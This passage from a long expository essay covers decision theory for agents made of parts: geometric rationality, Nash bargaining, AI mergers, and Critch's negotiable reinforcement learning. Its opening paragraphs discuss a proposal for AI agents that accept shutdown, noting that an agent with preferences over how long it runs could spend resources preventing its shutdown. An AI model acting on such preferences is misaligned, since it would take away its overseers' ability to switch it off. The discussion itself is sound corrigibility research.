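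Thornley's proposal for AI agents that let people switch them off depends on the outcome of this dispute. The proposal, which he calls POST-agency in its 2025 version, gives an agent preferences only between futures in which it runs for the same length of time. If contracts, planning or training added preferences between futures of different lengths, the agent could have a reason to spend resources on preventing or causing its own shutdown.

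Wentworth says that, for this purpose, the gaps matter only if they affect what the agent does. If an agent arbitrarily adopts a plan to protect its off switch from being pressed, he argues, finding other plans equally acceptable does not make it safer. Petersen replies that Thornley's proposal contains further conditions meant to rule out such plans, but had not yet worked out formally how an agent would behave if it followed both those conditions and Dynamic Strong Maximality.

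## Should an agent be fair to its own parts?

Several contracts would leave both John and David better off, and the argument for contracts doesn't determine which one they should sign. Scott Garrabrant proposes a rule: multiply the parties' gains and pick the option with the largest product. An agent that treats its own parts this way may prefer a lottery between two options to either option for certain, which an expected utility maximizer never does. In *Geometric Rationality*, a series of eight online posts, Garrabrant (2022) accepts this consequence and rejects the independence axiom.

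### Multiplying instead of adding

An ordinary expected value is a probability-weighted sum. To find the geometric expectation, we instead raise each possible value to the power of its probability and multiply the results:

G[f] = f(x₁)^P(x₁) × f(x₂)^P(x₂) × …

The geometric expectation equals the exponential of the expected logarithm. An even chance of $50 or $200 has an expected value of $125 and a geometric expectation of $100. If there is any chance of ending with nothing, the geometric expectation is zero. A Kelly bettor maximizes the geometric expectation of wealth. Garrabrant prefers this description to "maximizes expected log wealth" because the result is in dollars rather than log dollars, a unit he doesn't understand.

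Nash bargaining applies the same kind of average to people. John Nash proposed it in 1950 for two parties who can both gain from an agreement. They work out what each would get without an agreement and discard any option that would leave either worse off. They then choose the remaining option with the largest product of gains. If one party should count for more, its gain gets a larger exponent. Garrabrant treats each exponent as the probability that you are that party, supposing you forgot which one you were. The weighted product is then the geometric expectation of your gain.

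His main example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who have to choose a city to live in for the rest of their lives. The couple is the agent, and Alice and Bob are its parts. The following utilities fit his story. Each person gets zero if they don't agree, and both have equal weight.

| City | Bob's utility | Alice's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
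| California | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

Suppose for now that they can't move to California. Then Boston beats Atlanta. With equal weights, the geometric expectation is the square root of the product, so comparing the products gives the same ranking.

Multiplying the utilities has an advantage over adding them, because changing the scale of one person's utilities doesn't change which city wins. A utility function has no fixed zero point or unit, so it is meaningless to say that Bob gets twice as much from Boston as Alice does. If we add the utilities, Atlanta wins by 0.7 to 0.6. If we first halve all of Alice's numbers, which doesn't change what she wants, Boston wins by 0.5 to 0.4. If we multiply instead, halving Alice's numbers halves every product, so Boston wins either way.

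But the zero point matters. If we subtract 0.1 from all of Alice's numbers, Atlanta's product becomes 0.05 and Boston's 0.04, so Atlanta wins. To use Nash bargaining, we therefore need to know what happens without an agreement and how much weight each party has, but not how to compare one person's unit of utility with another's.

The couple can do better than either city by drawing lots. If they go to Atlanta with probability q and to Boston otherwise, Bob's expected utility is 0.4 − 0.3q and Alice's is 0.2 + 0.4q. The product is

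0.08 + 0.1q − 0.12q²,

which is largest at q = 5/12. Bob then expects 0.275 and Alice about 0.367, and the product is about 0.101. No expected utility maximizer would strictly prefer this lottery to both cities, because the expected utility of a lottery always lies between the utilities of its best and worst results.

Garrabrant also shows that Nash bargaining reconciles two older ideas of fairness. A utilitarian maximizes the sum of people's utilities, and an egalitarian maximizes the utility of whoever has least. Both need a way to compare one person's utility with another's. Suppose we choose units so that Alice and Bob each get 1 from the lottery. Atlanta is then worth 18/11 to Alice and 4/11 to Bob, and Boston is worth 6/11 to Alice and 16/11 to Bob. Both cities give a total of 2, so no choice gives the couple a total above 2, and none gives both of them more than 1. The lottery is therefore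 a best choice for both the utilitarian and the egalitarian.

### Why the two averages differ

Garrabrant's formal definition extends this rule to any agent that ranks lotteries. An agent is geometrically rational if there are utility functions U₁, U₂ and so on, with values between 0 and 1, and weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1, such that it likes lottery M at least as much as lottery L exactly when

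(E_L[U₁])^w₁ × (E_L[U₂])^w₂ × … ≤ (E_M[U₁])^w₁ × (E_M[U₂])^w₂ × …

Here E_L[U₁] is the ordinary expected value of U₁ under lottery L. An expected utility maximizer is the special case in which one utility function has all the weight.

The inner average is arithmetic because each part is an ordinary expected utility maximizer. Alice will accept a loss in one of her possible futures for a larger expected gain in another, but she objects to accepting a loss for Bob's gain, so the average over the parts is geometric.

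If both averages were arithmetic, the agent would maximize the expected value of a weighted sum of its parts' utilities. If both were geometric, it would maximize the expected value of a weighted sum of the logarithms of those utilities. Either way, a single utility function would describe it. For example, with two geometric averages, the couple's lottery between Atlanta and Boston would score about 0.071 on the same scale as the products, between the scores of the two cities. Only an arithmetic average inside a geometric one gives an agent that the standard model can't describe.

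### A job in California

Now suppose Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California. If he gets it, they will move there. Before they hear, they have to decide where to live if he doesn't.

With Atlanta as the fallback, Bob expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 and Alice expects 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28, for a product of 0.2296. With Boston as the fallback, Bob expects 0.88 and Alice expects 0.2, for a product of 0.176. So the couple chooses Atlanta, although it would prefer Boston if California had never been a possibility. Because Bob already has excellent prospects, improving Alice's raises the product more than an equal improvement in his.

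This violates the independence axiom, because mixing an 80% chance of California into both options changes which one the couple prefers. With these utilities, any chance of California above 1/18, or about 6%, is enough to make Atlanta the better fallback.

A merchant could try to exploit this with a Dutch book. The couple chooses Atlanta as their fallback, and then Bob doesn't get the job. The only cities left are Atlanta and Boston, and Boston has the higher product. The merchant offers to change their destination to Boston for a penny, and if they accept, they have paid to reverse their own decision.

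Garrabrant replies that the couple would refuse, because they chose a policy before they knew the result and they keep to it. Bob accepted Atlanta as the fallback in return for a good chance of California, and the deal still holds even though they didn't get California. Decision theorists call such behaviour updateless, because the agent still gives weight to possibilities it knows didn't happen. Garrabrant also says the couple should act this way even if they never discussed a fallback. If the job offer disappears overnight, they can ask what they would have agreed to and do that.

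The reply protects the couple from the merchant, but it conflicts with Gustafsson's principle that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen. *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post, sides with Garrabrant. It argues that research on updateless agents suggests the most reflectively stable agents, those with no reason to change how they make decisions, may violate the independence axiom.

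Once the job has fallen through, Bob is the unlucky one, and Atlanta gives him only 0.1. One commenter on Garrabrant's posts suggests that a fair agent should do more for whichever part has had worse luck, which here means moving to Boston. The rule with two geometric averages scores policies by how fairly each possible result treats the parts, and it also favors the Boston fallback, by about 0.167 to 0.157. That rule satisfies the independence axiom, so Garrabrant's violation of the axiom depends on a particular view of fairness, in which having had a good chance of something compensates for not getting it.

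### Fixed weights and Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in the 1950s that seems to forbid the couple's behaviour. Suppose each member of a group has a utility function, and the group has one too. As Diffractor, in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, summarizes the result, if the group ranks x at least as high as y whenever every member does, its utility function must have the form

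b + a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + …,

where b is any number and none of the weights a₁, a₂ and so on is negative.

The proof's main idea is that the group must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, so its expected utility depends only on theirs. All of these expected utilities are linear in the probabilities, so the group's must be a linear combination of the members'. The weights can't be negative, or the group would sometimes object to a change that all its members like.

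No such weights fit the couple's preferences. Suppose Alice's utility counts a times as much as Bob's. Moving from Boston to Atlanta raises her utility by 0.4 and lowers his by 0.3, so the couple prefers Atlanta if a is above 3/4 and Boston if it is below. The chance of California does not affect this comparison.

But the theorem assumes that the group's own preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, including independence, the axiom in dispute. The product rule also respects unanimity in any single choice, because the product rises when both expected utilities rise. So the theorem shows that if the couple respects unanimity and satisfies independence, it can't change how it weighs its members. The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi on similar grounds in 1967, arguing that when only one of two people can have something, it can be better to give each a chance than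 to give it to one of them outright.

One of Garrabrant's critics replies that a rule like the couple's is a procedure for making group decisions, and that calling its results "preferences" is likely to cause confusion. Garrabrant asks why Bob should count as having preferences if the couple doesn't. This challenge is most persuasive to someone who already thinks Bob is made of parts with conflicting aims. Someone who thinks Bob is a single agent can reply that the cases differ because nobody inside him can be treated unfairly.

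### Two AIs that want to merge

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had reached a similar conclusion by asking when two AIs would agree to become one. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared them with two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each side has private information. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to get everyone in the company to serve its aims. AIs could create a new AI to pursue their goals, so Dai thought they might find merging much more attractive than companies do.

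Less than two months later, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) described two AIs that would refuse such a merger. One wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for example by fighting a destructive war or splitting the universe in half.

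Suppose two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants staples, create a new AI whose utility function is the sum of theirs. The new AI will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is tiny. If the original AIs know in advance which goal that is, the AI with the other goal won't agree to the merger. Dai argues that each would agree only if its own goal had close to a 50% chance of being pursued. The merged AI would therefore have to prefer an even chance of paperclips or staples to either one for certain, so two "rational" AIs could merge only into an "irrational" one.

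A commenter on Garrabrant's posts suggests that the two AIs hand over their power, flip a coin that both trust, and then build an AI that maximizes only the winner's utility function. This solves the practical problem, but the coin flip has to come first, because a merged AI with the summed utility function would have no reason to flip the coin. Until the coin lands, the two AIs as a pair still prefer the lottery to either of its results, as the couple does.

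Other readers ask why the chances should be close to even. An AI that would probably win a war can demand more than half. Suppose the paperclip AI would win with probability 0.3 and the staple AI with probability 0.5, and otherwise both would lose. Suppose also that a merger guarantees success for the chosen goal, and that paperclips are chosen with probability q. The product of the two AIs' gains over war is then (q − 0.3)(0.5 − q). This product is largest at q = 0.4, so the AIs should use a coin that favours staples by 60 to 40.

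Dai adds that different beliefs can block a merger even if the AIs' goals don't conflict. Two AIs find a locked safe and can try a combination tomorrow for $1. Each values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure of its own guess, but their guesses differ. Separately, each will try its guess, since 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. A merged AI with the average of their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, worth 1.35, which is less than 2, so it wouldn't try either. Both AIs would therefore refuse to merge.

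### Ways to keep the independence axiom

Another commenter would keep the axiom by describing the outcomes in more detail. "Atlanta after the job fell through" and "Atlanta when there was never a job" then count as different outcomes. A single utility function can rank Atlanta above Boston in the first case and below it in the second.

This works for the example, but the couple's choice also depends on the odds. If Bob had had only a 1% chance of getting the job, the couple would still prefer Boston to Atlanta after it fell through. The description of each outcome would therefore have to include that probability. If outcomes can include the odds they came from, the axiom rules out very little, because we can describe almost any pattern of choices this way. The commenter still has a reasonable complaint, since it is strange for an agent's preference between two cities to depend on how likely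 a third one used to be.

Payments offer a more practical solution. In *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, Alice and Bob bargain over how to split some tokens, and Bob has more to gain from them. If they consider only the possible splits, Nash bargaining gives some tokens to each. But both would be better off if Bob took all the tokens and paid Alice. The post attributes the worse result to a problem description that left out options people usually have.

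The same applies to the choice of city. Suppose any payment from Bob to Alice raises her utility by twice as much as it lowers his, on these scales. They could agree on Boston as the fallback, and Bob could pay Alice if they move to California. A payment that lowers Bob's expected utility by 0.05 leaves him with 0.83 and Alice with 0.30. Both do better than with the Atlanta fallback, which gives Bob 0.82 and Alice 0.28.

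If they can make unlimited payments at this rate, the couple should always choose the city with the highest value of twice Bob's utility plus Alice's, and then use payments to divide the gains. The weights are fixed, so the couple satisfies the independence axiom. Garrabrant agrees that people who can compensate each other at a fixed rate should behave like this. He says he chose a very large decision for his example because it isn't obvious that Bob could compensate Alice for it. His argument therefore applies to agents whose parts have no good currency for paying each other.

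### Fairness over a series of choices

A rule that is fair in each choice can leave everyone worse off over several choices. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two offers the couple will get. If they refuse the offer, each gets 0.5. The heads offer gives Alice 0.8 and Bob 0.25, and the tails offer does the reverse. The product of their two values is 0.25 if they refuse and 0.2 if they accept, so they refuse once the coin has landed. But if they always accepted, each would expect (0.8 + 0.25)/2 = 0.525 before the flip. Philosophers have raised this objection to moral theories that give priority to people with poor prospects, and it resembles Soares's example of the million-dollar deals.

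Garrabrant's couple avoids the loss if it chooses a policy before the flip. Always accepting gives a product of about 0.276, which is higher than 0.25. But after the coin lands, the couple has to give one person 0.8 and the other 0.25, which it would have rejected as unfair if it had first considered the problem then.

The policy also depends on when planning is assumed to start. If the couple makes its first plan after the coin lands, it refuses the offer. The same happens if Alice decides after heads, Bob decides after tails, and each plans only from the first choice they face. Everyone could instead plan from the beginning of time, but most parties to the bargain didn't exist then, and it is unclear what prospects they had. A mind that changes over the years has a milder version of this problem, because some of its present desires may have had no part in any earlier bargain.

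The longer the couple plans ahead, the more it resembles an expected utility maximizer. Take the policy with Atlanta as the fallback, which gives Bob 0.82 and Alice 0.28. A small change in the policy changes the logarithm of the product by approximately

(change for Bob)/0.82 + (change for Alice)/0.28.

The chosen policy maximizes the product, so it also maximizes the weighted sum Bob/0.82 + Alice/0.28. If another policy had a higher weighted sum, the couple could raise the product by randomizing and choosing that policy with a small probability, but the product is already as large as possible. Alice's utility counts about 2.9 times as much as Bob's in this sum.

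An observer who saw the couple carry out this one policy could describe it with a single utility function, as with Petersen's agent. The violation of independence appears only when we compare different problems. Without California, the corresponding sum gives Alice's utility 3/4 the weight of Bob's, which makes Atlanta and Boston equally good. A maximizer of that sum would be willing to draw lots between them but have no reason to insist on it.

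*Geometric UDT*, published by Demski in November 2025, uses bargaining to choose a single policy and stays within the standard axioms. UDT is updateless decision theory, Dai's proposal that an agent should follow whatever policy looked best before it had any evidence. In Demski's example, an AI's designers give even odds to two hypotheses, that people value rainbows or that they value puppies. The AI can find out which is true within three seconds of being switched on. But under each hypothesis, what the AI would do in the world where the other is true also has value. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies.

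If the AI makes whatever people turn out to value, its expected utility is 95. If it makes rainbows in both worlds, its expected utility is 100, because it has an even chance of 200 or nothing. An updateless maximizer therefore makes rainbows even when it can see that people want puppies. Demski instead treats the two hypotheses as parties to a Nash bargain. If they reach no agreement, the AI updates on the evidence as usual, so the bargain must give each hypothesis at least as much as updating would. The resulting policy maximizes expected utility for some prior, but not for the designers' original even odds.

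Demski points out a general weakness of Nash bargaining. If two hypotheses are exact opposites, so that whatever is good according to one is equally bad according to the other, no agreement can give both a gain. The product of the gains is then zero for every option that leaves no party worse off, even if some of them would greatly benefit all the other parties. Nash bargaining would therefore give an agent with two directly opposed desires no guidance about anything else.

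### How many parts does an agent have?

Garrabrant thinks a person should also treat their different desires fairly. He imagines someone who is two thirds devoted to saving the world and one third devoted to playing video games. This person could be in any of five kinds of world, and an hour of work does twice as much good in world 2 as in world 1, three times as much in world 3, and so on.

If we model the person as two parts, Nash bargaining has them play all the time in worlds 1 and 2 and work all the time in worlds 3, 4 and 5. The total amount of play across the five worlds satisfies the part that wants to play. But Garrabrant objects that a person who wants to play video games wants to play them in the actual world, so if they are in world 5, it doesn't help that they would have played all day in world 1.

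He therefore divides the desire to play into five parts, one for each world, each with a fifteenth of the total weight. The desire to save the world remains a single part because it concerns all the worlds. The best share of time to spend working in world i is now (i − 1)/i, which is none in world 1, half in world 2, and 80% in world 5. The person's desires differ between the two models only in whether play in one world can make up for a lack of it in another, so the answer depends on where we draw the boundaries between parts.

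Thompson sampling, another technique that Garrabrant counts as geometric rationality, also depends on this choice. Suppose you must pick one of two slot machines and think the first has a 70% chance of paying better. Thompson sampling has you play the first with probability 70%. *unpacking geometric rationality*, an exposition from December 2025, derives this from Nash bargaining by giving each machine an advocate that only wants its machine played. If the first machine is played with probability p, the weighted product is p^0.7 × (1 − p)^0.3, which is largest at p = 0.7. The exposition calls it odd that the advocates care about being chosen rather than about money. If both cared about money, they would agree on whichever machine had the higher expected payout.

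Garrabrant warns against dividing an agent too finely. If every action has its own advocate, the agent may spread its choices among them and never pursue anything effectively. So he keeps some parts that maximize ordinary expected utility and applies the geometric average only between them. He has no general method for deciding how to divide an agent into parts.

Kelly bettors place the same total bet whether or not some of them merge, and Garrabrant hoped that bargaining would work similarly at every scale. *unpacking geometric rationality* shows that it may not. Suppose a team of two is deciding whether to work with an outsider. Each of the three would get nothing alone, but the team members would get 1 each by working together without the outsider. Project X would give 2 to each team member and 10 to the outsider, while project Y would give 3 to each team member and 4 to the outsider.

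If all three bargain as individuals, X wins by 40 to 36. If the team bargains as one party, we have to subtract the score of 1 it already has. Its gain is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 from X and 3 × 3 − 1 = 8 from Y, so Y wins by 32 to 30. With more people, more teams might form if negotiations fail, and the right starting point for the bargain becomes harder to identify, a problem the exposition leaves open.

It also asks what the smallest parts could be if they aren't expected utility maximizers. One suggestion is that each part counts something in the world, such as dollars or bananas. Multiplying simple scores can even produce a target. If one part's score is a person's temperature T in degrees Fahrenheit and another's is 197.2 − T, the product is largest at 98.6. But above 197.2 degrees the second score becomes negative and this way of bargaining no longer works. No living person could get that hot,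 but a general theory of agents shouldn't depend on such limits.

Garrabrant concedes that his series is far from a complete theory. He published it after giving up on finding a firmer foundation, and he doesn't consider his formal definition good enough for general use. He also accepts that Kelly betting is no evidence against the independence axiom, since it fits expected utility with a logarithmic utility function. The case against the axiom rests mainly on Nash bargaining, and he says he doesn't know where its zero points should come from. When Alice's zero point moved by 0.1, the couple ended up in a different city. We could at least ask what each member of a couple would do if they separated, but the parts of one mind can't separate, so it is much less clear what each would get without an agreement.

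## Who steers when the members of a coalition disagree about the facts?

Garrabrant's couple disagreed about cities but agreed on Bob's chances of getting the job. When the members of a coalition disagree about the facts as well, the best deals they can make give more control over the coalition's goals to whichever member predicts events better. Critch proved this in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) for any two parties that build one machine to act for both, such as two countries with a shared AI system or a couple with a household robot.

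### A cake and a coin

Suppose Hana and Theo want the same cake, which can't be divided. Each values getting the cake at 1 and going without it at 0. They own a robot that will watch a coin flip and then give one of them the cake. Hana thinks the coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, and Theo thinks it has a 20% chance. Each knows the other's estimate but isn't persuaded by it.

The robot could draw lots, which would give each of them a 50% chance of getting the cake. But they can do better by having the robot give the cake to Hana after heads and to Theo after tails. Each then expects to get the cake with a probability of 80%. These estimates add up to 160% because at least one of the two is wrong about the coin.

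Suppose the robot has a single probability for heads and a single utility function that depends only on who gets the cake. The bet is then a lottery over who gets the cake, and an expected utility maximizer never strictly prefers a lottery to all of its possible results. The robot may prefer the bet to drawing lots, for example if it expects heads and favours Hana, but then it likes giving Hana the cake outright at least as much as the bet.

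A robot that doesn't care who gets the cake could carry out the bet by using the coin to break the tie. Critch rules this out with an example in which the cake can be cut. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects a value of 27, compared with 20 if the robot cuts the cake in half.

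A robot that maximizes a fixed weighted average of their utilities gives Alice the whole cake only if her weight is at least 2/3, and gives Bob the whole cake only if Alice's weight is at most 1/3. No single weight allows both, so this robot can't carry out the bet, however it breaks ties.

### The weighting formula

A policy specifies what the machine does after every possible series of observations. Critch calls a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both parties, when each judges by their own beliefs and utility function. His theorem says that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if there are starting weights w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative and adding up to 1, such that the machine always chooses the action that maximizes

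w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[U₂].

P₁(observations) is the probability party 1 assigned in advance to everything the machine has observed so far, given the machine's actions. E₁[U₁] is the utility party 1 expects from the action and the rest of the policy after updating on those observations. The terms for party 2 are defined the same way. The machine therefore evaluates each party's interests using that party's own beliefs, and gives more weight to the party whose beliefs predicted the observations better.

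*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) states the theorem for a stricter definition of Pareto optimality, in which a policy is optimal only if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for the other. The formula doesn't quite guarantee Pareto optimality in this sense, because a machine that gives one party zero weight might harm that party without benefiting anyone.

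Suppose Hana and Theo start with equal weights. After heads, Hana's interests count for 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and Theo's for 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so she gets the cake. After tails, the numbers are reversed and he gets it. Any starting weight for Hana between 20% and 80% leads to the same policy. Above 80%, she gets the cake however the coin lands, which is also Pareto optimal. The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights, so the parties still have to bargain over them. Each will compare the offer with what they could get without an agreement.

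If we rescale the weights to add up to 1 after each observation, they change by Bayes' rule, like the wealth of Kelly bettors. Suppose the robot sees three heads in a row, and Hana and Theo both treat the flips as independent. Hana's weight is then 64 times Theo's. Theo still gets his way on anything that matters more than 64 times as much to him as it does to her.

Scott and Kay buy fruit by the same formula. Their pool weights each bettor's taste in fruit by the probability that bettor gave to the coin's result. If they had agreed about the coin, the weights would have stayed fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

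### Why the weights have to move

Critch's proof starts by drawing each policy as a point on a graph, with party 1's expected utility on one axis and party 2's on the other. The machine can choose between two policies at random before it observes anything, so every point on the line between them is also available. This makes the set of available points convex, meaning that it has no dents. If no available point is better for both parties than a given one, we can draw a straight line through that point with every available point on it or below it. The line's slope gives a pair of weights for which the policy maximizes

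w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂],

where both parties form their expectations before the machine has observed anything. For Hana and Theo, always giving Hana the cake is the point (1, 0), always giving it to Theo is (0, 1), and the bet is (0.8, 0.8). With equal weights, the bet scores 0.8 and the other two score 0.5.

The proof then replaces the two parties with one imaginary agent. This agent believes that someone tossed a hidden coin before the start, with probabilities w₁ and w₂ for its two sides. The side it landed on determines which party is right about how the world works and whose utility function the agent should maximize. The agent's expected utility from any policy equals the weighted sum above. To maximize it, the agent should update its beliefs about the coin by Bayes' rule after each observation. Its probability for party 1's side is then proportional to w₁ × P₁(observations), which gives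 the formula in the theorem.

A single Bayesian can represent Hana and Theo after all, but only if its utility function depends on a fictional fact about whose values are correct. Seeing heads makes this agent more confident that Hana should have the cake. Critch considers this interpretation unnatural because it confuses what is true with what is good. But he notes that many people feel they can answer moral questions by observing the world. He suggests that if a person's mind approximately followed such a policy, shifting towards one utility function might feel like finding the answer to a moral question.

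The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Theo knows that Hana has examined the coin and he hasn't, he should move towards her view before he agrees to any bet. Critch suggests that parties might also trade some of their weight for information, but he leaves the method for future work.

### Can the coalition have its own beliefs and values?

Hana and Theo might prefer a robot whose beliefs about the coin and values about the cake are each a compromise between theirs. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, showed that such a compromise is generally impossible. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, that its values depend only on its members' values, and that its choices are always Pareto optimal. They also assumed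 that the group adopts any belief all its members share. Under these conditions, one member must dictate the group's beliefs. Philippe Mongin proved a related impossibility result in 1995 for Leonard Savage's standard model of choice, in which people have their own subjective probabilities.

The cake example shows why a compromise fails. Hana and Theo both prefer the bet to any lottery that gives Hana the cake with a probability q between 20% and 80%. Suppose the group gives heads a probability p and would rather Hana had the cake. The bet then gives Hana the cake with probability p, so the group prefers it to the lottery only if p is greater than q. To share its members' preference for every such q, the group needs a p of at least 80%. So unless the group is more confident of heads than either member, it has to adopt Hana's beliefs exactly.

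By the same reasoning, a group that favours Theo has to adopt Theo's beliefs. A group that favours neither is indifferent between the bet and the lottery, although both members prefer the bet. If the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, it can't use Hana's probability when it favours her and Theo's when it favours him. Critch's machine avoids the impossibility by making the weight it gives to each party's values depend on that party's beliefs, so it doesn't keep beliefs and values separate.

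Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, instead reject the requirement that a group always respect unanimous preferences. In their example, two gentlemen consider a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0, and losing, which means death, at −5. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so both prefer to fight. But they agree only because their conflicting beliefs about who will win offset their conflicting wishes about who should, and Gilboa and colleagues see no reason for society to endorse the duel on that basis.

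Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) require the group to be indifferent between two options when all its members are, but only if the members agree on the probabilities of the options' outcomes. This condition holds if and only if the group's probabilities and utility function are each a weighted sum of its members'. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) also requires the group's preferences to change by Bayesian updating. Given continuity and a minimal unanimity condition, the group must still combine its members' utilities linearly, but it must combine their probabilities geometrically.

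The cake that can be cut raises the same problem as the duel. Whatever the cake's colour, the bet gives Alice and Bob a total utility of 30, while cutting the cake gives them 40. A parent who counts their utilities equally could reasonably ignore their bet and cut the cake. But if the robot can't be built unless Alice and Bob both agree, they will both prefer one that carries out the bet. Critch's argument is therefore more persuasive for a coalition that needs its members' consent than for an outsider who wants what is best for them.

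### Betting with influence

Demski applies Critch's theorem to coalitions whose members choose a joint policy for themselves. Garrabrant had suggested to him, as a very informal conjecture, that some class of "nice" agents would place Kelly bets with their influence. Demski supposes that the members agree on a Pareto optimal policy and are superrational, meaning they can cooperate by reasoning about each other even if nobody enforces their deals. By Critch's theorem, their weights then change as if the members had bet them by the Kelly rule.

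Critch's theorem and the match between Kelly betting and Bayes' rule both have proofs, but Demski assumes that superrational agents can solve the problems of bargaining and reach a Pareto optimal agreement. His argument also doesn't prove Garrabrant's conjecture, because Garrabrant had a very different notion of influence in mind.

Demski found the result strange because the Kelly rule suits someone whose utility is the logarithm of their stake, and few coalition members value influence that way. Once the coin has landed, a weight of 51% gets Hana the cake just as surely as 80%, so she has no selfish reason to want the extra weight. Demski concluded that the members bet altruistically, because exchanging weight this way is best for the whole coalition.

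A commenter replied that self-interest is enough to explain the bets. Alice and Bob both prefer the bet to splitting the cake as long as half a cake is worth less than 27 to each of them. If they start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 90% and Bob's 10%. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while cutting it scores the value of half a cake. The robot therefore starts cutting the cake at the same point where Alice and Bob would want it to. On this view, Bob's remaining 10% reflects how much he cared in advance about a case he thought unlikely. Demski seems to have accepted this.

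The size of the bets can change what the robot does. Suppose half a cake is worth 24, and Alice and Bob each bet only half as much weight as the Kelly rule recommends. After the robot sees red, Alice's weight is 70%. Giving her the whole cake scores only 21, so the robot cuts it. It also cuts the cake after green, so Alice and Bob each get 24 instead of the 27 they would expect with full Kelly bets. But Kelly bets are only one way to describe a good policy, since different weights often lead to the same actions. The discussion left open whether members who made one mutually beneficial trade at a time would arrive at Kelly bets.

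### Members who lose their say

A deal that both parties like at the start can look very bad to one of them later. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, simulated an agent moving on a grid for two parties who want it to reach different goals. Party 1 believes that the agent's moves always succeed, while Party 2 believes that a fifth of them fail.

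In a world where every move succeeded, the agent first headed for party 2's goal. Each successful move multiplied party 2's weight relative to party 1's by 0.8. The agent turned towards party 1's goal after eight successes, when this ratio had fallen to about a sixth of its starting value. In a slippery world, the first move failed. Party 1 had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero, and no later observation could restore it.

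Desai and colleagues also ran 100 simulations from each point on the agent's path to estimate how much reward the losing party, Party 2, still expected. Its expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply, which shows when a party might be tempted to stop cooperating. Critch and Russell warn that such contracts help only if the parties are willing to uphold them after the bets are over. The agent was designed to follow the formula, so its behaviour isn't independent evidence for the theorem.

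In *Complete Class*, Demski (2018) jokingly calls the result "Critch's Futarchy theorem". Futarchy is the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that people vote on values but bet on beliefs. A citizen who bets badly under futarchy loses money but keeps an equal vote, whereas members of Critch's coalition bet their votes. A reader asked whether people with unusual values and crazy beliefs would end up with nobody respecting their values. Demski answered that they would, and that this might be too harsh.

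Demski argues that members should be allowed to bet away their own influence because nobody has the right to stop them. Members would look for ways around a rule that forbade such bets, and they would have less reason to bet sensibly if the coalition gave free influence to anyone who ran out. He also expects that people wouldn't want to bet away their whole share, and that the winners would want to look after anyone who did. The formula protects members who strongly dislike ending up with nothing, as long as their utility functions reflect this. For example, if half a cake is worth 28 to both Alice and Bob, the robot cuts the cake whatever its colour. But Demski concedes that there may be a strategic reason to be more lenient, since someone who gets no cooperation from the coalition has no reason to cooperate in return.

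Each member also has only one weight for all subjects, so if Theo is wrong about coins, he loses influence over decisions that have nothing to do with coins. Demski thinks a realistic system should take account of what each member is good at predicting. He says members of a system like logical induction could also do this themselves by adopting each other's views on particular subjects.

A NIPS reviewer of Desai and colleagues' paper doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fairer result that leaves some gains unclaimed. Another reviewer thought the paper's formula would prevent cheating because it rewards parties for supplying accurate beliefs, but Critch lists honesty as an unsolved problem.

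In the example of Alice and Bob's cake, Bob can gain by lying about his beliefs. Suppose they start with equal weights and half a cake is worth 20 to each of them. Bob is 90% sure the cake will be green, but he claims to think that red and green are equally likely. If the cake is red, giving it all to Alice scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 (leaving out the equal starting weights), while cutting it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 28, so Bob gets half. If it is green, he still gets the whole cake. Judged by each person's real beliefs, the lie raises Bob's expected utility from 27 to 29 and lowers Alice's from 27 to 18, which is less than the 20 she would have got if they had agreed to cut the cake whatever its color.

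## Can a market choose actions and values as well as beliefs?

Critch's machine chooses actions for its members, but somebody first has to learn their beliefs and utility functions, and Bob could gain by lying about his. In a market, the parts act for themselves. The simplest way for a market to choose actions is to take the action that looks best according to its prices. This can fail because a bet about an action the agent never takes never pays out, so a wrong price can last forever. Auctions work better because a bidder pays for control of the agent and then gets the results, good or bad. Ngo would add votes on what the agent should value, but nobody has formalized his whole proposal.

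### Five dollars or ten

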